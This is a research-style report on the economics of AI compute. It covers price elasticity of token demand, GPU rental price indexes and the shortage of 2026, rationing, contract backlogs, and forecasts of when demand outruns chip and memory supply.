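The three cloud studies used different methods and different customers, so the apparent decline in elasticity may not be real. If it is, the reason may be that in 2013 many companies still ran their own servers and could move work to the cloud when prices fell. Once most of that work had moved, further price cuts had less to attract. Demand for AI might likewise be elastic for some years and inelastic later. Hull and Sattath point out that none of the studies measures demand for the matrix arithmetic that AI runs on.

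With so little evidence available, people who need an elasticity for a model pick one that seems reasonable. Pass (2026), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, expects demand for inference to have an elasticity above 1 because lower prices open up new uses, and tries values of 0.5, 1.5 and 3. The energy forecasts mentioned above use values below 0.7, and neither the paper's values nor the forecasts' are based on measurements of AI demand.

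### Why the estimates can mislead

Customers switching between providers can produce a high measured elasticity even when total demand doesn't respond to price at all. Suppose two providers each process 100 million tokens a day of the same model at the same price. One cuts its price by 10%, and 6 million tokens a day move to it from the other, leaving the cheaper provider with 106 million and its competitor with 94 million. Comparing the two gives an elasticity of about 1.1, but the total is still 200 million.

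Some of this switching is automatic, because OpenRouter lets users leave the choice of provider to its software, which takes price into account. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the measured sensitivity to price.

Other weaknesses make demand look less elastic than it is. When tokens become cheaper, it can take a company a year to notice the opportunity, build a product, test it and find customers. Day-to-day comparisons exclude nearly all of this response. Demirer and colleagues accept that yearly price declines may raise use much more than daily ones, and they consider the rapid growth in tokens consistent with that.

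Shortages also hide demand, because a provider whose chips are already fully used can't serve much more traffic when it cuts its price, however many customers want it. Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in their data, where higher speed went with slightly lower use, probably because heavy traffic slows a provider down. They also used advertised input prices, which differ from what a customer with a lot of cached input pays. Random error of this kind usually pushes an estimate towards zero.

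The estimates based on providers also cover only open models, because closed models rarely have several sellers with different prices. In the last week of Borri and colleagues' data, open models processed 48% of the tokens but accounted for only 15% of the spending.

Model releases are another way to look for extra demand. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) tracked daily use on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped, so customers were mostly replacing one model with the other. When Google released the cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash, no comparable model lost traffic, and the new model soon had more traffic than any of them. That looks like new demand, although some of it may have come from customers who had previously used Google's models outside OpenRouter.

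During those three months, OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 50 billion to over 250 billion a day. At April prices, spending rose from $85,000 to over $200,000 a day. The average price per token therefore fell by about half, because much of the growth was in cheaper models. However, Demirer and colleagues found that most major releases throughout 2025 caused no unusual jump in total tokens. The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from xAI. New models may still account for much of the long-run growth, since products built on them can take months to attract users.

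### Buying better models instead of more tokens

All of these estimates count tokens, but customers can also respond to lower prices by choosing a better model. If software improvements cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third, a customer could keep the same level of ability and use a third of the compute. If the customer instead switches to a model that needs three times as much compute per token, total compute returns to its original level even though token use hasn't changed. A study of token use would find an elasticity of zero, while the rebound in compute would be 100%.

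Many customers have done something like this. Demirer and colleagues found that the average list price of the tokens people used stayed near $1 per million for input throughout 2025 and moved between $2 and $4 for output. Meanwhile, the median token came from a more capable model, with a score on an index of benchmark results of 0.44 in December, up from 0.30 in January. At the end of the year, prices were about 4% higher for each additional 0.01 on that index, so a model with the December score cost roughly 70% more than one with the January score.

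Borri and colleagues object that list prices differ from what customers pay. In their records, the average price paid fell by about 30% during the same period. Part of the difference must come from prompt caching, since Demirer and colleagues could not observe cached tokens. If 45% of tokens were cached and cost a tenth of the usual price, and all tokens otherwise cost the same, the average price would fall by about 40%.

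Even a 30% fall in the average price is small compared with the fall in the price of a fixed level of ability. A 13-fold drop in that price over a year would have cut the average by more than 90% if customers had stayed at the same level. Instead, they used most of the gain to move to better models. On OpenRouter, they also moved towards expensive models over the longer period. Closed models rose from 16% of tokens and 52% of spending in the first week of 2024 to 52% of tokens and 85% of spending in April 2026.

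Bain analysts cited by Fortune say that companies feel compelled to upgrade rather than keep their current models and pocket the savings. In Zhang and Zhang's theory of the pressure on model developers (*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, 2026), a model's value depends on how it compares with its competitors. If a developer stops investing, its model loses value as competitors improve theirs, even if it performs as well as before. An efficiency gain in training therefore doesn't let developers train less, because competitors will use the same gain to improve their models.

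However, customers don't always upgrade to better models. In December 2025, nine out of ten OpenRouter tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or lower, although the best available model scored above 0.7. People who used AI for translation paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, while those working on search engine optimization paid $1.40. A translator whose current model is good enough has little reason to pay for a better one. For that kind of work, efficiency gains do reduce the compute per token, so total compute use depends on how many more tokens people use.

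### Do agents make demand more elastic?

Zhang and Zhang argue that agents change how companies respond to price. When tokens get cheaper, a company that sells an AI service can serve more customers, but it can also redesign the service, for example by letting its agent reason for longer, call more tools or carry more memory from one session to the next. The number of tasks and the tokens used per task both rise, and because total use is their product, their elasticities add. If tasks have an elasticity of 0.6 and tokens per task 0.8, total use has an elasticity of 1.4, which is enough for a Jevons paradox even though neither response would be by itself.

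A coding agent might need 1,775,000 input tokens today if it reuses saved facts from yesterday's session, compared with 4,225,000 if it carries yesterday's full history. If the price of input tokens falls by 58%, the full history costs what the saved facts used to cost. A designer who keeps to the same budget and thinks the agent works better with the full history will switch, and input tokens rise 2.4-fold. This change in memory design alone gives an elasticity of 1, and any increase in the number of tasks would push it above 1.

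There may also be tasks that nobody does yet because they cost slightly too much. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes new workloads becoming worthwhile once the price of tokens falls below a threshold. Suppose a company would pay 50 cents to have an agent check each change to its software. At $1 a check it buys none, and at 40 cents it checks every change. Its demand is extremely elastic as the price falls past 50 cents, then barely responds to further cuts. The effect on the whole market depends on how many tasks have a threshold just below today's price, which nobody has counted.

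Zhang and Zhang also ran a simulation, in which use grew enough as prices fell that efficiency gains raised total demand for compute. The simulation contains only the mechanisms the theory assumes, so it can show that the theory is consistent but not that companies behave this way.

The estimates from OpenRouter can't refute the theory either. They compare prices from one day to the next, and companies don't redesign their agents every time a provider changes its price. A better test would follow the same customers over a year or two and measure how their tokens per task change after a large, lasting price cut.

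The existing records are mixed. Agentic requests went from almost none of OpenRouter's tokens to about half in roughly two years, as the theory predicts. But models also became much better at using tools over that time. An agent that fails at most of its tasks isn't worth running at any price, but it may be worth a high price once it succeeds, so much of the increase probably belongs in *A*. Companies' efforts to move agentic requests to cheaper models are better evidence that price matters, because they show customers reacting to growing bills. Customers react partly by choosing models that need less compute, which works against a Jevons effect.

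### Does reasoning have a saturation point?

Earlier uses of computing eventually ran into human limits, since people can watch only so many hours of video and read only so many search results. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, argue that reasoning models have no such limit, because more computation keeps giving better answers. A model can follow a longer chain of thought, try several approaches or check its work again. In training, it can generate new practice problems for itself. They expect that developers would probably use even a 10-fold gain in hardware efficiency and a 1,000-fold gain in software efficiency for deeper reasoning and larger deployments.

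That prediction requires an elasticity of at least 1 over a 10,000-fold increase in efficiency. Demand for compute would grow 2.5-fold at an elasticity of 1.1, but fall by 60% at 0.9. The argument thus depends on a difference in elasticity that is far too small to detect with current estimates.

Wiesner and colleagues also say that better performance takes exponentially more compute, but this premise supports their conclusion less than it may seem to. Suppose each doubling of the reasoning on a question adds 10 cents to the value of the answer. The customer should keep adding reasoning until a little more would cost as much as it is worth, which happens at about 14 cents of spending per question, whatever the price of compute. The elasticity is therefore exactly 1, and after a tenfold efficiency gain the customer buys ten times as much reasoning for the same 14 cents, while the hardware does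 the same amount of work as before.

Cheaper reasoning would push the elasticity above 1 if it also made new questions worth asking. But many questions can be fully answered, and once a model has found the bug or solved the equation, more reasoning adds nothing. Reasoning tokens also rose much more slowly than cache reads on OpenRouter, so agents' long contexts seem to have added more to token use than deeper reasoning has. The case for unlimited demand is strongest for open-ended work such as research, where solving one problem leads to the next.

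The sceptics have some historical support. Wiesner and colleagues cite figures showing that the world's data centres did 6.5 times as much computation in 2018 as in 2010 but used only about 6% more electricity, so the work done per unit of electricity rose about 6.1-fold. Even if cheaper computing had caused all of the growth in computation, the elasticity of demand would have been only just above 1, and some of the growth surely came from people getting online for the first time. But electricity is only part of the cost of computing. If the full cost fell by less than 6.1-fold, the same growth would imply a higher elasticity.

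Agents remove one of the limits that held back demand in those years, since they can use tokens while nobody is watching. But someone still has to pay for the tokens and find a use for the results. A company that runs a hundred agents overnight needs people to decide the next morning what to do with the work, unless it leaves those decisions to agents too.

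## Market evidence: rental prices, rationing and backlogs

Chips became more expensive to rent in 2026, as economic theory predicts when demand outgrows capacity. A one-year contract for an H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022, cost 60% more in October than a year earlier. But in November, contract prices for Nvidia's newest chips fell, and some AI companies were trying to resell excess capacity they had rented.

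### The price of an H100 since 2023

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists two price series that go back to 2023. The first shows the middle half of one-year contract prices in a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The second is a composite index that combines the survey with an hourly average of prices from cloud companies and online marketplaces.

| Period | One-year contract, $ per hour | Composite index, $ per hour |
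|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | not given |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | 6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 3.91 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | not given |

The contract price fell 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, using the middle of each range. Latent.Space's *H100 prices are melting UP* attributes the early part of the slump to demand that had been temporarily inflated. The price then rose, although most people in the market had expected it to keep falling as the cheaper-to-run Blackwell chips arrived.

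The 60% rise is SemiAnalysis's figure, from a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times ran as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. It implies an H100 rental price of about $2.72 in October 2026, close to the bottom of the 2023 range. By then the price had recovered about three-quarters of its earlier fall. The rise looks larger than it would from most other starting points because October 2025 was the low. Measured from late 2024, the increase is 36%.

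The composite index hardly moved while the contract price rose almost 40%. The index gives extra weight to large cloud companies, and SemiAnalysis explains that providers seldom change their on-demand prices, the hourly rates for customers without a contract. When demand rises, they usually run out of chips before they raise prices. On-demand H100s were sold out from February to April 2026, so few new customers could rent at the posted price.

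Silicon Data (2025) describes its indexes as on-demand prices, adjusted for location and for the network between the chips. Ornn, a New York data company, tracks spot prices, which providers charge for short rentals of whatever capacity is free. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published Ornn's data in October, but news reports of its post give different figures for the H100's price rise since January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35%, while the Russian report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54%. The higher number is probably the gap between the actual price and what the H100 would have cost if it had lost value evenly over six years.

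Reported prices also depend on whether a source counts deals or listings. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of deals at neoclouds, companies that buy chips to rent out, with a sample of 36 listings. One neocloud, Nebius, raised its list prices in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). Digital Citizen reports the Silicon Data figures.

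| Measure | What it tracks | H100 price per hour in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis survey | One-year contracts | about $2.72 in October |
| Ornn | Spot rentals | up about 35% from January to October |
| Silicon Data | On-demand rentals | just under $2 in January, near $3 by August |
| Neocloud index in EconoTimes | Completed deals | $2.74 in mid-October |
| Listings in EconoTimes | Advertised rates | median of $3.53 in mid-October |
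| Nebius | Its own on-demand list price | $3.85, then $4.50 from 1 October |

Rental prices for the same chip ranged from $2.72 to $4.50 in the same month, so comparing an old figure from one index with a new figure from another doesn't show whether prices rose. Prices did rise in each of these series that covers more than one date.

### Blackwell's spring jump

Spot prices for Blackwell chips rose faster. In April, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times reported Ornn's price as $4.08 an hour, up 48% from $2.75 two months before. The investor Tunguz, using the same index, found that the price rose 114% in six weeks, from a low of $2.31 in early March to $4.95.

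The size of the price increase again depends on the starting date. According to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*, spot prices for the B200 and the H100 fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter. If Tunguz's $2.31 was the low point, the B200 cost about $3.00 in January, and its late-April price was 65% higher than in January.

Ornn's H100 spot price was therefore falling in the same quarter that SemiAnalysis's contract price rose by about a third. Contract buyers were paying for a year of future use and may have expected the shortage, while the spot market is small and trades leftover capacity. But SemiAnalysis also found no short-term capacity to rent in those months, which is hard to reconcile with a falling spot price. It was April or May before both series indicated a shortage.

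Tunguz points out that the jumps in Blackwell prices coincided with major model releases. This is weak evidence that the releases caused the jumps, because the leading companies release models so often that almost any jump would happen close to a release.

### Why the price of an old chip matters

High sales of new chips don't prove that compute is scarce. Sales rise whenever factories make more chips, and buyers may be betting on demand that never comes. A new chip can also sell well because it does the same work for less money, which would make compute cheaper.

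The H100's rental price rose even though the computing power of new chips sold was still growing about 2.5-fold a year, by Epoch AI's count. An old chip should lose value as better ones arrive. If its rent rises instead, customers must want more capacity than the new chips provide.

The H200 is an even clearer case. The price gaps that Tunguz gives put it at about $2.03 on Ornn's index in early March. By late November Ornn's price was $6.53, according to Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. It had more than tripled in nine months. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives similar prices for 28 November, from an index it does not name:

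| Chip | Price per hour | Change in a week |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | +2.1% |
| H200 | $6.88 | +14.7% |
| B200 | $9.52 | +4.7% |
| B300 | $10.85 | −5.7% |

The B300 cost only 1.6 times as much to rent as the H200. Yet in Li's index the GB300, the B300's full-rack counterpart, has eight times the H200's capacity for agents. If customers could get as many of the new chips as they wanted, nobody would pay more than about $1.36 an hour to run agents on an H200. The H200 rented for $6.88 an hour, so either customers couldn't get enough of the new chips, or they used the H200 for work where its disadvantage is much smaller.

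The H100 and H200 do the same amount of arithmetic, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of fast memory and the H100 has 80. The H200's price was more than twice as high, which suggests that renters were short of memory in particular, as we would expect if long agent sessions drove demand. But the premium may be recent or specific to this index, because in October Nebius listed the H200 at only 20% more than the H100. Chinese demand may also contribute to the premium. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* reports a record price for five-year H200 leases in north-west China, where export controls limit the alternatives.

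Higher costs for new hardware can also raise the rental price of old chips. In early 2026 memory chips became much more expensive, and server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen. SemiAnalysis reports that some operators then delayed or cancelled new clusters. This would have made old chips more valuable even if demand hadn't grown. But higher costs alone don't explain why providers have no chips left to rent, because customers who refuse the higher price should leave chips free for others.

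Rental prices didn't rise for every old chip. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracked posted prices at 75 providers from October 2024 to November 2026. The median for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06, while the median for the group that includes the H100 and H200 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. These medians are rough because the listings change from month to month, but they suggest the shortage didn't extend to the oldest chips.

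### The price falls of late 2026

On 4 December SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 had dropped 10% in November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. For many contracts, this was the first monthly fall. In late November SpaceX, which rents out part of its AI data centres, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12.

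SemiAnalysis attributes the November fall to new supply, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). For most of 2026, large AI and cloud companies had reserved almost all new chips for five years. Few chips were rented for less than three years, so prices for those shorter terms were unreliable. Then more than 600 megawatts of capacity came to market through an Nvidia programme with smaller cloud companies, mostly on contracts of one to three years. New American export rules freed another 300 megawatts that foreign customers had been renting. At SemiAnalysis's ratio of about 24,000 GB300 chips per 50 megawatts, this combined capacity could power about 430,000 chips. SpaceX is also building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity on short terms.

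CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) cites analysts at New Street Research who see no price collapse at SpaceX. They think the company merely brought small customers' rates close to what Anthropic and Google already paid. They may be right, but SpaceX gave up the large premium it had been charging small customers, so those customers must have found other options or lost interest.

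Other reports suggest that some buyers had overestimated their needs. 世界新聞網's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* cites a report in The Information in which brokers describe AI companies that regret renting so much computing power. One well-known start-up was reselling capacity even though its main business earned tens of millions of dollars a month. Prices for multi-year leases had fallen sharply, according to the same report.

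Token prices fell too. According to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), customers bought 79% more tokens from large models in November than in October, but the average price dropped 39%, so spending rose only 8%. Spending had grown 40% in October. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) attributes the lower prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

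A company that can't serve its existing customers has little reason to start a price war. OpenAI and Anthropic may have had more spare capacity by November than in spring, or they may have accepted losses to win customers before the new capacity arrived. Part of the drop in the average price must also come from customers switching to cheaper models, which need less compute per token. Phillips quotes the lead economist at Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, as saying that the heaviest users of AI were slowing their spending fastest.

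### Rationing and longer contracts

Posted prices understate the shortage of early 2026, because sellers also turned customers away. Anthropic rationed tokens by limiting use at peak hours, OpenAI did so by closing Sora, and cloud companies rationed chips. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100-generation chips, half the providers it asked had none. Customers who already had chips kept them. Some renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier, and some committed through 2028.

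Longer contracts shut out small customers in particular. In late 2025 CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, raised its prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one. Hindustan Times reports that by October 2026 cloud companies often wanted up to 30% of the money upfront, and sometimes also a guarantor.

These terms can cost a start-up far more than the higher hourly rate. One start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and couldn't find a suitable contract. At $2.72 an hour per GPU, two months would cost about $480,000. A three-year contract for the same chips would cost $8.6 million, and a 30% deposit alone would be $2.6 million. The start-up would then have to resell 34 months of capacity or leave the chips idle. Y Combinator solved the problem by setting up a shared cluster,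 and some venture capital firms now rent chips and pass them on to the companies they back.

AI companies also sought computing power from their rivals. In March an Anthropic co-founder went to Elon Musk's xAI to negotiate a rental, which became Anthropic's deal with SpaceX. Anthropic's chief executive also asked Meta for chips, but Meta declined for the time being. Google, one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, pays SpaceX about $920 million a month for additional computing power.

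SpaceX is itself short of some kinds of capacity. In December Musk wrote that the company would "desperately want to rent" chips to run its Grok models, so that it could use its own Colossus 2 data centre for training. He asked only for GB300s that were already running.

### What backlogs show

A supplier's backlog is the value of signed orders it has not yet delivered. Cloud companies present large backlogs as proof of unmet demand, but three features of the contracts make the totals hard to interpret.

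Longer contracts raise a backlog without any increase in use. When CoreWeave moves a customer from a one-year contract to a three-year one, that customer adds three times as much to the backlog, even if it rents the same number of chips. Two companies can also count the same capacity in their backlogs. SemiAnalysis describes deals in which a large cloud company rents a cluster from a neocloud and then rents it to an AI laboratory, so the neocloud and the cloud company both have a signed order for the same chips.

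The third problem is that commitments can be cancelled. Sen reports that Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX through 2029, with payments of $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. From early 2027, however, 90 days' notice is enough to end the agreement, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). From then on, only about three months of payments are certain at any time, or $9.3 billion, which is less than 8% of the $120.5 billion.

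Anthropic may use that right. Its executives told analysts in November that the rental would not continue past the middle of 2027, and SemiAnalysis reported that the company would probably not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. But Musk says Anthropic told him it would very probably rent much more. If Anthropic does leave, that would not necessarily mean it needs less compute. It has large commitments elsewhere, pays extra for short-term capacity, and can run the same agents more cheaply on newer chips.

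Suppliers' promises can be conditional too. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), an opinion article, reports that Nvidia cut its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion in November and made them depend on the neoclouds' ability to raise money. It also cites a CNBC report that Microsoft was dropping some of its neocloud suppliers while building more of its own capacity.

The wait for new capacity is a better measure of scarcity than the size of the backlog. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis found that customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September, so a new customer had to wait at least five months. By early December, a buyer could order 20,000 GB300s for February, a wait of about two months, and bargain over the price.

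### Other explanations for the shortage

Flat subscriptions add to demand for chips by encouraging extra use, but they do not appear to be the main cause of the shortage. Companies that rent GPUs pay by the hour, so their extra use is not free. If flat plans were the main cause, the shortage should also have eased as providers switched to charging by the token. Anthropic began moving its enterprise customers to per-token pricing in April, and the contract price of an H100 rose by about another 13% between then and October.

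Hoarding is harder to dismiss. Hindustan Times reports that some companies signed for more capacity than they needed because they couldn't count on getting it later. Customers with on-demand chips wouldn't give them up for the same reason. If every buyer tries to rent 20% more than it will use, rents rise 44% at an elasticity of 0.5, which is more than H100 rents rose between October 2025 and March 2026.

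Chip prices don't show whether buyers are using chips or hoarding them. The share of rented chips in use could show this, but no provider publishes it for its customers. The next best evidence is resales, which increased in late 2026, suggesting some hoarding. Anthropic's outages and peak-hour limits suggest that it wasn't hoarding, since it would have used any idle chips to avoid them. Hoarding therefore probably explains more of the shortage among start-ups than among the largest laboratories. The slump after 2023 shows how quickly demand from hoarding can disappear.

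A shortage caused by **delayed data centres** would be temporary. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the Wall Street Journal that suppliers had cancelled many announced projects or built much less than planned. Arcee, an AI start-up, lost a deal for money and compute when its partner's data centre was late.

Prices for future delivery help to test this explanation. According to CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, a future price above today's suggests growing demand or lasting limits on supply, while a lower one suggests that buyers expect more supply or weaker demand. In April, some companies were paying more than the current rate to secure future capacity, according to Silicon Data figures reported by SiliconANGLE (2026). By late November, SpaceX was offering its H200s for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's current price. Some of that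 gap may be a discount for a very large order. Still, the change from a premium to a discount suggests that buyers and sellers had come to see the H200 shortage as temporary.

**Sellers' interests** influence much of the evidence. SemiAnalysis sells its price data and helps to arrange rentals. Ornn creates financial products based on GPU prices, Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and Musk's SpaceX rents out chips. On 20 October Musk told investors that customers "hounded relentlessly" for more of SpaceX's compute, and about five weeks later the company cut its prices. S&P Global Energy, a long-established publisher of commodity prices, has started daily GPU price assessments, which should give buyers another source to check prices against.

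Sellers' statements are weaker evidence than what buyers pay. Anthropic had no reason to pay a premium for short-term compute unless it needed the chips. SemiAnalysis reported the November fall as promptly as the earlier rises, so it doesn't seem to have kept bad news out of its figures for commercial reasons.

**Training**, rather than agents, may have taken the chips. Musk says rents are still rising for large blocks of GPUs with fast networks but falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs, where network speed matters less. Large training runs need thousands of closely connected chips, while a few racks can serve even a very large model. If he is right, training was pushing prices up in late 2026, and capacity for inference was getting easier to find. But he gave no figures, and SpaceX most wants to sell large blocks.

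Customers' use caused at least the peaks in the shortage. Anthropic's peak-hour limits covered only weekday mornings, Pacific time, when offices are open in both Europe and the eastern United States. A shortage caused by round-the-clock training alone would be about as bad at midnight as at noon. The H200's high price relative to the H100's is also better explained by demand for inference than by demand for training, because the H200's extra memory helps most with long contexts.

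Neither observation fully separates demand for inference from demand for training, because a company can move chips between the two uses. When SpaceX rents chips for Grok's inference to free its own for training, the rental appears as demand for inference even though a training run is the reason for it. The same ambiguity arises when laboratories reserve most of their compute for research, because their customers may reach usage limits at 9 a.m. while a training run continues in the same data centre.

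## Forecasts: how long demand could outrun supply

The price falls of November 2026 may be a pause in the shortage or the start of its end, and earlier forecasts disagree about how long the shortage will last. On 27 October SK hynix (2026), the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, told investors that demand for memory chips would exceed supply through 2030. On the same day MacCarthy (2026), in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, called the shortage temporary and predicted that companies would build more data centres than customers need. In May, Epoch AI had expected the market to split, with the largest models scarce and expensive while older abilities kept getting cheaper.

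### When demand would pass supply

Epoch AI's capacity model gives a starting point for putting a date on the shortage. At the end of 2025, the newest Nvidia chips could produce about 6 billion output tokens a second for requests of 25,000 tokens. Epoch AI put demand at current prices between 200 million and 4 billion, based on what software engineers would use if they all worked like those at Meta or Apple. It expected capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. If both rates hold:

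**years until demand passes supply = ln(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ ln(demand growth ÷ capacity growth)**

At the high end of the demand estimates, capacity starts at 1.5 times demand. The ratio of demand to capacity grows 2.9-fold a year, so demand passes supply after about 0.4 years, in May 2026. At the low end, capacity starts at 30 times demand, and demand passes supply after 3.2 years, in early 2029. A twentyfold difference in estimated demand therefore moves the date by less than three years.

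Better software matters more. If it cuts the compute needed per token to a third each year, and customers use all of that gain to do the same tasks with less compute, the chips can serve 10.2 times as many tokens each year as the year before. Demand grows only tenfold a year, so it never catches up with supply. The table also covers a smaller software gain and the slower growth of Google's API traffic.

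| Yearly growth in demand | Yearly software gain spent on the same tasks | Years, from 4 billion tokens a second | Years, from 0.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | None | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 10-fold | 2-fold | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | Never | Never |
| 4.6-fold | None | 1.3 | 11 |
| 4.6-fold | 2-fold | Never | Never |

The result therefore depends on how customers use the gains. If they move to better models that need three times as much compute per token, that cancels a threefold software gain and the first row applies again. Both starting figures are also rough. The 6 billion covers only about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and it assumes that no chip does any training. Correcting for both would leave the figure unchanged if the other chips served tokens equally well and 40% of all chips served customers.

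Actual use can't exceed capacity, so the crossing date is when sellers have to raise prices or ration. A crossing in May 2026 fits the jump in Blackwell rents that spring. But at the same growth rates, demand would have been about 1.8 times capacity by early December, when contract prices for the newest chips had already started to fall. Either demand grew less than tenfold, or capacity and software improved faster than the first row assumes.

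### The case for scarcity until 2028 or 2029

Customers can start more agents in an afternoon, while a chip plant takes years to build. Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia said in April that demand is limited by "how many bots we decide to spin" rather than by the world's population, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reports. Galabov also thinks efficient models have not reduced the need for compute, because the work keeps getting more complex.

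Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reports that the five largest cloud companies have tripled their capital spending since 2024, to more than $750 billion. Over the same period, investment by some 50 of the biggest makers of chips, servers, chipmaking tools and cooling equipment has grown about 50%. In 2026, these suppliers will invest at most 33 cents for every dollar the cloud companies invest. A new chip plant takes two to three years to build, so any plant meant to relieve a shortage in 2028 has to be under way already.

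MacCarthy quotes Morgan Stanley's estimate that demand for new data-centre capacity will be 56 gigawatts in 2027 and 86 in 2028, while supply will be 51 and 68. The 2028 shortfall is about a fifth of that year's demand for new capacity, but a smaller share of total capacity. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026) gives the bank's figure of 136 gigawatts worldwide at the end of 2026. Adding the estimates for both years gives a supply of 255 gigawatts at the end of 2028 and demand of 278, about 9% more. At an elasticity of 0.5, that gap would raise prices by about 19%. This calculation is rough, partly because the estimates may define capacity differently. Much of the 136 gigawatts also does ordinary computing, so AI customers would face a larger shortage than the average suggests.

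The same bank forecasts 316 gigawatts for 2030. If the world reaches 255 by the end of 2028, it would need to add only 61 over the next two years to meet that forecast, less than in 2028 alone. Together, the forecasts imply that construction peaks in 2028, though the bank may have based them on different assumptions.

Memory makers have the longest order books. SK hynix said its ordinary and high-bandwidth memory is "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars*. It has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, up from 10 a quarter earlier. But signed agreements cover only a little more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and the claim otherwise relies on volumes that customers are still discussing. SK hynix also has good reason to want customers to believe that waiting won't help, because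 it earned an 80% operating margin in the third quarter.

### What limits supply, and when each limit could ease

AI computing requires processors, memory, packaging plants to join them, and buildings with electricity to run the finished chips. A shortage of any one holds up the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the main bottleneck moved from packaging in late 2024 and early 2025 to memory later in 2025. Epoch AI expected memory to stay the bottleneck through 2027 and advanced processors to become a more serious one over the next few years.

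**Memory chips** are scarce partly because their makers halted new plants in 2023, when they were losing money, and now have nowhere to put more machines (upcurious, *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*). High-bandwidth memory worsens the shortage because it uses more silicon. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that it takes about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory, and that the ratio will approach four with the generation that began shipping this year. A memory maker that moves production from laptops to AI chips therefore gets only a third or a quarter as many bits. Makers have also had less incentive to make this switch in 2026, because ordinary memory became about as profitable as high-bandwidth memory.

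Estimates of the gap vary widely. Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, reports that supply will cover about 60% of demand for high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2027. Maruccia also reports that manufacturers need to raise output by 12% a year to close the gap but will manage 7.5%. After two years at those rates, output would be 92% of what the market needs. The difference is probably because the growth rates cover all memory, while the 60% figure covers only the kind that AI chips use.

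Software could ease the shortage faster than new plants could. When Google published TurboQuant, an algorithm that reduces the memory AI needs, memory makers' share prices briefly fell, according to Hindustan Times. Long agent sessions would gain the most from such methods because the KV cache takes up so much of their memory.

**Advanced processors** come mostly from TSMC of Taiwan, and the new generation of AI chips uses its 3-nanometre process. In 2024 and 2025 the four leading American designers of AI chips took only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor capacity, by Epoch AI's count, so they could get more by outbidding phone makers. The capacity left to bid for is shrinking. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Phones were due to use 437,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers (the silicon discs on which chips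 are made) in 2026. According to upcurious, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers, so even all of the phone makers' wafers would supply only about 8 gigawatts of data centres.

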